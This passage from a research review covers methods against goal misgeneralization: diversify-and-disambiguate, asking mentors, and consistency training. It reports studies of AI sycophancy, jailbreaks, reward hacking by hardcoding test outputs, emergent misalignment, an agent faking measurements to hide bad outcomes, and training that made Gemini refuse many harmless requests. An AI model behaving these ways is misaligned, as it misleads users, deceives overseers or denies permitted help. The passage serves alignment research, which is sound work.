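The claim about labelled training data is therefore too strong. The original labels need not separate the goals if the developer has other examples where the goals differ and some way of deciding what is right in those examples. An ordinary distinguishing level provides both, because the reward function scores it. DivDis and ACE obtain the examples and the means of judging them separately, which can save a lot of labelling. It also means that nobody has to name the proxy in advance, although Armstrong and colleagues did know which object to move.

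The prudent agent's rule needs no human choice, but it helps only if the agent can satisfy both goals. In the corridor with the coin in cell 2 and the door in cell 7, an agent that starts in cell 4 can reach the coin in two steps and then walk to the door, arriving on the seventh step. The average of the two rewards is (0.9 + 0.9⁶)/2 ≈ 0.72, compared with 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 for going straight to the door. If the coin were in cell 1 instead, reaching either object would end the episode. Both choices would be worth 0.41, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the coin under this rule.

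### When the intended goal is not among the hypotheses

The choosing stage can select only from the hypotheses found in the first stage. If the intended hypothesis is missing, the choosing stage "cannot make up for it" (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*).

In one test by Lee and colleagues, no head learned to classify the hardest pictures well. Each image was a collage of four small pictures, all of which predicted the label in training. With four heads, the best head for handwritten digits reached 99.4% accuracy, but the best head for the hardest pictures, photographs of objects, reached 53.4%, barely above chance. The upper bound for the photographs was 68.7%. If the photographs had defined the intended goal, labels would only have identified the least bad head, though its low accuracy on those labels would have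 been a warning. Similarly, a person who sees two wrong images from ACE could reject both, but the agent would still have no third hypothesis.

Benoit and colleagues investigated why methods like DivDis can miss good hypotheses. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the two features agreed in half of the unlabelled images, and D-BAT when they always conflicted. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data departed from a method's best condition. If the features always agree in the unlabelled images too, both methods can be expected to do no better than chance. Likewise, unlabelled pictures of the original corridor would not help separate the coin from the door.

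Disagreement alone also doesn't guarantee that any head is accurate. Suppose two unlabelled photographs both show cows, and three heads answer "camel, cow", "cow, camel" and "camel, camel". Any two heads agree on at most one photograph, so they are diverse, yet none gets more than one right. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any number n of photographs and as many as 2n − 1 heads.

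In practice, the methods rely on inductive bias to make the heads disagree about something meaningful. Switching from the best combination of network and pretraining to the second best lowered scores by up to 20 points, and finding more hypotheses did not help. With one such network on Waterbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1% whether it found two hypotheses or five.

### Later versions of the idea

Researchers have since kept the approach of learning several hypotheses and then choosing between them, but changed how both stages work. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of ACE for image and text classifiers. It pushes the heads to disagree only on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. The developer sets a minimum share of examples on which the concepts should differ. With 1,000 examples, two heads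 and a minimum of 10%, the standard version takes the 50 examples that the first head is most likely to label 0 and the second 1, and trains both heads to be more confident in those labels. It does the same for the 50 examples most likely to get the opposite labels.

The minimum is an assumption, and ACE's results can depend heavily on it. On the original Waterbirds images, where a few training examples show birds against mismatched backgrounds, ACE's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 70.9% with a minimum of 50% but 53.9% with a minimum of 10%. DivDis scored 67.7% and standard training 51.1%. Daniels and colleagues also acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree about unrelated features.

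They also applied ACE to language models that have to detect tampering with measurements. In the trusted training data, "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always coincide. In the untrusted data, an agent may have faked the measurements to hide a bad outcome. It never tampers when the outcome is good, so whenever the two hypotheses disagree, the outcome must be bad. The developers can therefore tell which head learned which hypothesis without any labels from the untrusted data. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialized method on one of two benchmarks, and on the other it beat the standard baselines but not that method.

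In the choosing stage, *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) gives more weight to the heads that best fit a few labelled examples from the new setting, instead of keeping only one head. This needs no retraining and lets one model adapt to users who want different things.

### Asking for help

An agent can also postpone choosing between goals until it meets an unfamiliar situation, then ask a mentor what to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this option for cases where no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals. The mentor's answer serves as a late label, so it is useful only if the agent asks before it makes a mistake.

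The CoinRun agent that could ask a mentor for help mostly asked too late. Trinh and colleagues also tried using an anomaly detector, which compares each image with those from training, to decide when to ask. On raw images, the detector did barely better than having the agent ask when it was unsure of its action, possibly because the coin occupies so few pixels. The mentor supplied only the next action, and the agent did not train on these answers, so its goal stayed the same.

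Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, then compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control, across 19 simulated tasks. No method came first in more than three tasks, and handing over at random was surprisingly competitive. In 15 tasks, policies trained directly on the test conditions did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal features. This fits the earlier finding that the CoinRun agent's features leave out the coin. However, the new CoinRun test changed the levels' difficulty, not the coin's position, so it measures capability more than goals.

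*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) also proves that an agent can learn safely even where some mistakes are permanent, if it can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar states. Under standard assumptions, its total regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so it needs help less and less often. Judging similarity would be difficult in CoinRun, because an agent that does not represent the coin might treat a level with a moved coin as familiar and never ask.

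Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let a robot ask about a particular feature instead of the next action. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The model for the probability of a demonstrated path τ makes the ambiguity explicit:

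P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)).

φ_i(τ) is the value of feature i along the path, θ_i is how much it matters to the person, and β_i is how consistently they attended to it. Only the product β_i θ_i affects the path, so a value near zero could mean indifference or inattention.

The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, using simulations to judge how much variation is normal. A language model helps exclude features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then states, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person gives new demonstrations with this in mind. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered people's preferences better with these targeted questions than with random questions or simply more demonstrations.

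The method needs a list of candidate features that includes the right one. It would also probably miss the ambiguity in CoinRun. If the coin is always at the wall, every successful demonstration ends at both the coin and the wall, so the final distance to each doesn't vary. Merker and colleagues treat low variation as a sign that the person attended to a feature, so the robot would have no reason to ask which of the two mattered.

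## Consistency training in language models

*Consistency training* is a family of methods for language models in which the developer trains a model to respond alike to variants of a prompt whose differences should not change the answer. The targets come from the model's own responses, so these methods need no correct answers. DivDis and ACE also use unlabelled examples, but to make hypotheses disagree.

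*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies consistency training to two common failures. A sycophantic model gives a wrong answer because the user prefers it. A jailbreak is text, such as a request to play a character without rules, that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases the model often behaves well when the user asks plainly, so its answer to the plain request can serve as the training target.

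### From edited images to edited prompts

One of their two methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. The developer takes a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two possible answers, and makes a wrapped copy which adds that the user likes the wrong one.
2. Before training begins, the model answers the clean prompt.
3. Training adjusts the model to give the same answer, y, to the wrapped prompt. It minimizes −log π_θ(y | wrapped), where π_θ(y | wrapped) is the probability of that answer under the model's current weights θ.

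Averaged over the answers that the original model π₀ might give to the clean prompt, this loss equals

KL[π₀(·| clean) | π_θ(·| wrapped)] + a constant,

which has the same form as DrAC's policy penalty. The clean prompt takes the place of the original image, and the wrapped prompt takes the place of the edited one.

The other method, activation consistency training (ACT), penalizes the squared difference between the network's activations on the two prompts. It resembles the matching penalty used with random convolution in CoinRun. ACT compares activations only over the ending that both prompts share, because matching every position made training unstable.

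BCT resembles image augmentation methods such as DrAC, but DrAC also trains on reward, which can correct an agent that behaves consistently but badly. BCT trains only on the model's earlier answer, so if that answer is wrong, training copies the mistake to the wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to avoid this.

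Text is also harder to edit safely than a picture, because an added sentence can carry evidence. One example wrapper includes the claim that a maths expert usually answers (B). This is a distraction in a test where (B) is wrong, but it would ordinarily be a reason to consider (B). Irpan and colleagues warn that the training might teach models to ignore too much. A later post, *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, reports that against some attacks, methods that act on internal representations either failed or also suppressed harmless behaviour.

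### Results against sycophancy and jailbreaks

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They then inserted wrong suggestions into questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy.

| Model | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
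| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on unmodified questions changed by at most 2.5 points. When the targets came from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. This drop is a good reason to train a model on targets it generates itself.

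For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only harmful requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly but fulfilled when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made Gemini overcautious. On one set of harmless requests that look suspicious, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. ACT reduced both rates less, to 52.2% and 95.2%.

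### Models with trained-in faults

The 2025 experiments mostly started from models whose plain answers were good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, instead trained faults into seven openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then measured how consistency training affected those faults.

One fault was reward hacking, or gaming a test, for instance by writing code that contains the expected outputs instead of a solution. Another was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic, here risky financial advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. The examples used to induce sycophancy were about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. Both "check the answer" and "agree with the user" fit these examples. The last fault was a misleading rule about restaurant reviews.

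In each experiment, Africa and Mani first fine-tuned a model on data that taught the fault. For five of their seven methods, they then had the faulty model answer new prompts and fine-tuned it on those answers. These five methods differ in how they obtain the answers. The other two, BCT and ACT, train on pairs of prompts.

The table shows how often the fault occurred before consistency training and the average change afterwards, in percentage points. For the five answer-generating methods, it gives the range of their averages. The 70B column covers only these five methods, with one run per method on each of two models.

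| Fault | Before (%) | Runs in which it fell | Five methods | BCT | ACT | 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | 111 of 175 | −27.7 to −1.5 | −48.5 | −55.2 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | 115 of 160 | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.5 | −17.2 | −22.2 |
| Ambiance rule | 40.3 | 86 of 173 | −3.9 to +2.5 | −13.2 | +9.5 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | 43 of 174 | −1.7 to +7.8 | +10.0 | +18.8 | +8.2 |

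The consistency training methods BCT and ACT reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs and emergent misalignment in 38 of 40, but general damage to the models may explain part of the improvement. The models averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with about 52% after the other methods; guessing gives 25%. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by base model gives lower MMLU scores for the other methods too. In the 70B models, reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs.

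Africa and Mani also used StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in their appendix treats this as an improvement, but their main text reads higher scores as more harmful compliance.)

Sycophancy usually increased, which seems to contradict the 2025 results. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to their models already being sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts. This is plausible, although their example of a clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so sycophancy there could only be something like unearned praise. The effect also depended on the starting model. On average, the five answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version.

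Some of the methods generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest on a measure such as the model's own confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and a fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is faulty 40% of the time. The higher-scoring of two random answers comes from the high-scoring half 75% of the time, so it is faulty in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of cases. Africa and Mani prove that selection cannot make a fault less common if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and cannot make it more common if they are less often faulty.

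In their experiments, though, scores were only weakly related to faults. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as much as training on one chosen from up to 16. They conclude that the reduction comes mainly from the shift in behaviour caused by fine-tuning on self-generated answers. Sycophancy was partly an exception, since it rose under most selection methods but not when the model trained on one unselected answer per prompt.

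### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

The review experiment most resembles the corridor with the coin and the door of the four. Its reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote these to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise), and five people rated each version.

Africa and Mani kept the positive reviews that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not. The model had to output each review's sentiment as a number from 0 to 4. Both "judge the review as a whole" and "give a high score if it mentions ambiance" fit these data. The first phase used 2,019 of the 4,038 filtered reviews. The test used 4,279 counter-examples, which are negative reviews that mention ambiance and positive ones that do not, so the two rules always conflict.

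After the first phase, the models followed the ambiance rule on 40.3% of the counter-examples on average, so they had learned a mixture of the two rules. They probably kept the intended rule because they had learned to recognize praise and complaints long before this training. Some of the 40.3% may be ordinary misjudgements, because a wrong score on a counter-example looks the same as following the ambiance rule.

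The next table shows the effect of consistency training on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It includes two comparison methods that Africa and Mani tested separately.

| Source of the training answers | Change in use of the ambiance rule (points) | Runs in which it fell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident of three answers | +2.2 | 28 |
| Best of three according to a separate ranking model | −3.9 | 61 |
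| Answer that agrees across formats | +2.5 | 36 |
| Revised draft | +0.1 | 48 |
| Answer with the model's own score attached | −2.7 | 60 |
| One plain answer (comparison) | +1.2 | 40 |
| Best answer according to an outside reward model (comparison) | +1.7 | 40 |
| BCT | −13.2 | 70 |
| ACT | +9.5 | 30 |

Africa and Mani found no significant tendency, on average, for any consistency training method to remove or strengthen the ambiance rule. The entrenchment in their title therefore refers mainly to sycophancy.

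A model that follows the ambiance rule would call the counter-example "Shabby decor and a rude waiter" positive whether it answered directly, reasoned step by step or filled in a structured form, because the format does not change the review. A model that judges the whole review would call it negative in all three formats. Each model's answers agree perfectly, so a method that favours agreement would not favour one model over the other.

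The reviews for the second phase presumably came from the unused half of the filtered set. If so, even correct labels would not have distinguished between the rules, because both rules give the same answer on every filtered review.

The point also holds more generally. Given a particular model and a set of prompts, the answers depend only on chance and not on what the designer wanted. Hence

P(intended rule | model, prompts, answers) = P(intended rule | model, prompts).

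Training the model on its own answers may still shift its reliance between two rules it has already partly learned, but nothing in those answers ensures that the shift favours the intended rule. The ranking model and the reward model learned from other data, so they do add outside information, but they changed the use of the ambiance rule by only a few points, and in opposite directions.

BCT's larger effect is harder to interpret. Prompt pairs can convey the designer's knowledge of which cue is misleading, but Africa and Mani give no example pairs for the reviews, only for sycophancy and financial advice. The model would also follow the ambiance rule less often if it no longer produced usable scores, which the low MMLU results make plausible.

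In the 70B models, the ambiance rule weakened in nine of ten runs. Their better grasp of sentiment from earlier training may explain this improvement. A developer could not have relied on such an improvement, since the same methods made reward hacking worse in models of the same size.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress brittle faults and amplify coherent ones. This fits reward hacking in the smaller models, where the faulty answers varied a lot, and sycophancy, where they followed a rigid template of praise. It doesn't clearly fit the reviews, because the rule "mentions ambiance, so positive" is simple and stable and should have grown stronger.

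### Editing out the ambiance cue

One could object that these methods used the wrong variants. A developer could instead remove the remark on ambiance from a copy of each review and train the model to give both versions the same score. The model could then no longer base its score on whether a review mentions ambiance.

But agreement does not determine which score the two versions should share. Abraham and colleagues illustrate their dataset with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has four stars out of five. The ambiance rule gives this review a high score and the copy without the decor a low one. If BCT used that copy as the clean prompt, it would train the model to give both the low score, so the model would stop relying on the cue but still get the review wrong.

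The developer therefore needs a correct score to hold fixed, and even a human rating may change when the review is edited. The example review gets only three stars once the remark about the decor is removed. Across the dataset, removing praise for the ambiance lowered the rating by 0.50 stars on average, and removing a complaint about it raised the rating by 0.91. Whether a review mentions ambiance is a nuisance feature, but what it says about ambiance helps define the correct rating, and deleting the remark changes both.

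As in the corridor, the edit adds the designer's belief to the data, because a developer who wanted to find reviews that discuss ambiance would keep the remark and rewrite everything else.

Edits can work when the developer knows both the cue and the correct score. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) describes a version of the dataset in which mentions of food correlated with the rating. The researchers used the known food and overall ratings to generate new versions of the reviews with different food mentions. This augmentation improved accuracy when the correlation changed, whereas naive augmentation reduced accuracy.

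In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used a similar filtered set but left the reviews unchanged. They instead added an instruction to each training prompt saying that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher sentiment. Because the prompt already stated this rule, training put less pressure on the model to learn it as a default. The researchers removed the instruction at test time, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse, so the benefit depended on naming the right cue. The method therefore requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour before training, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation.
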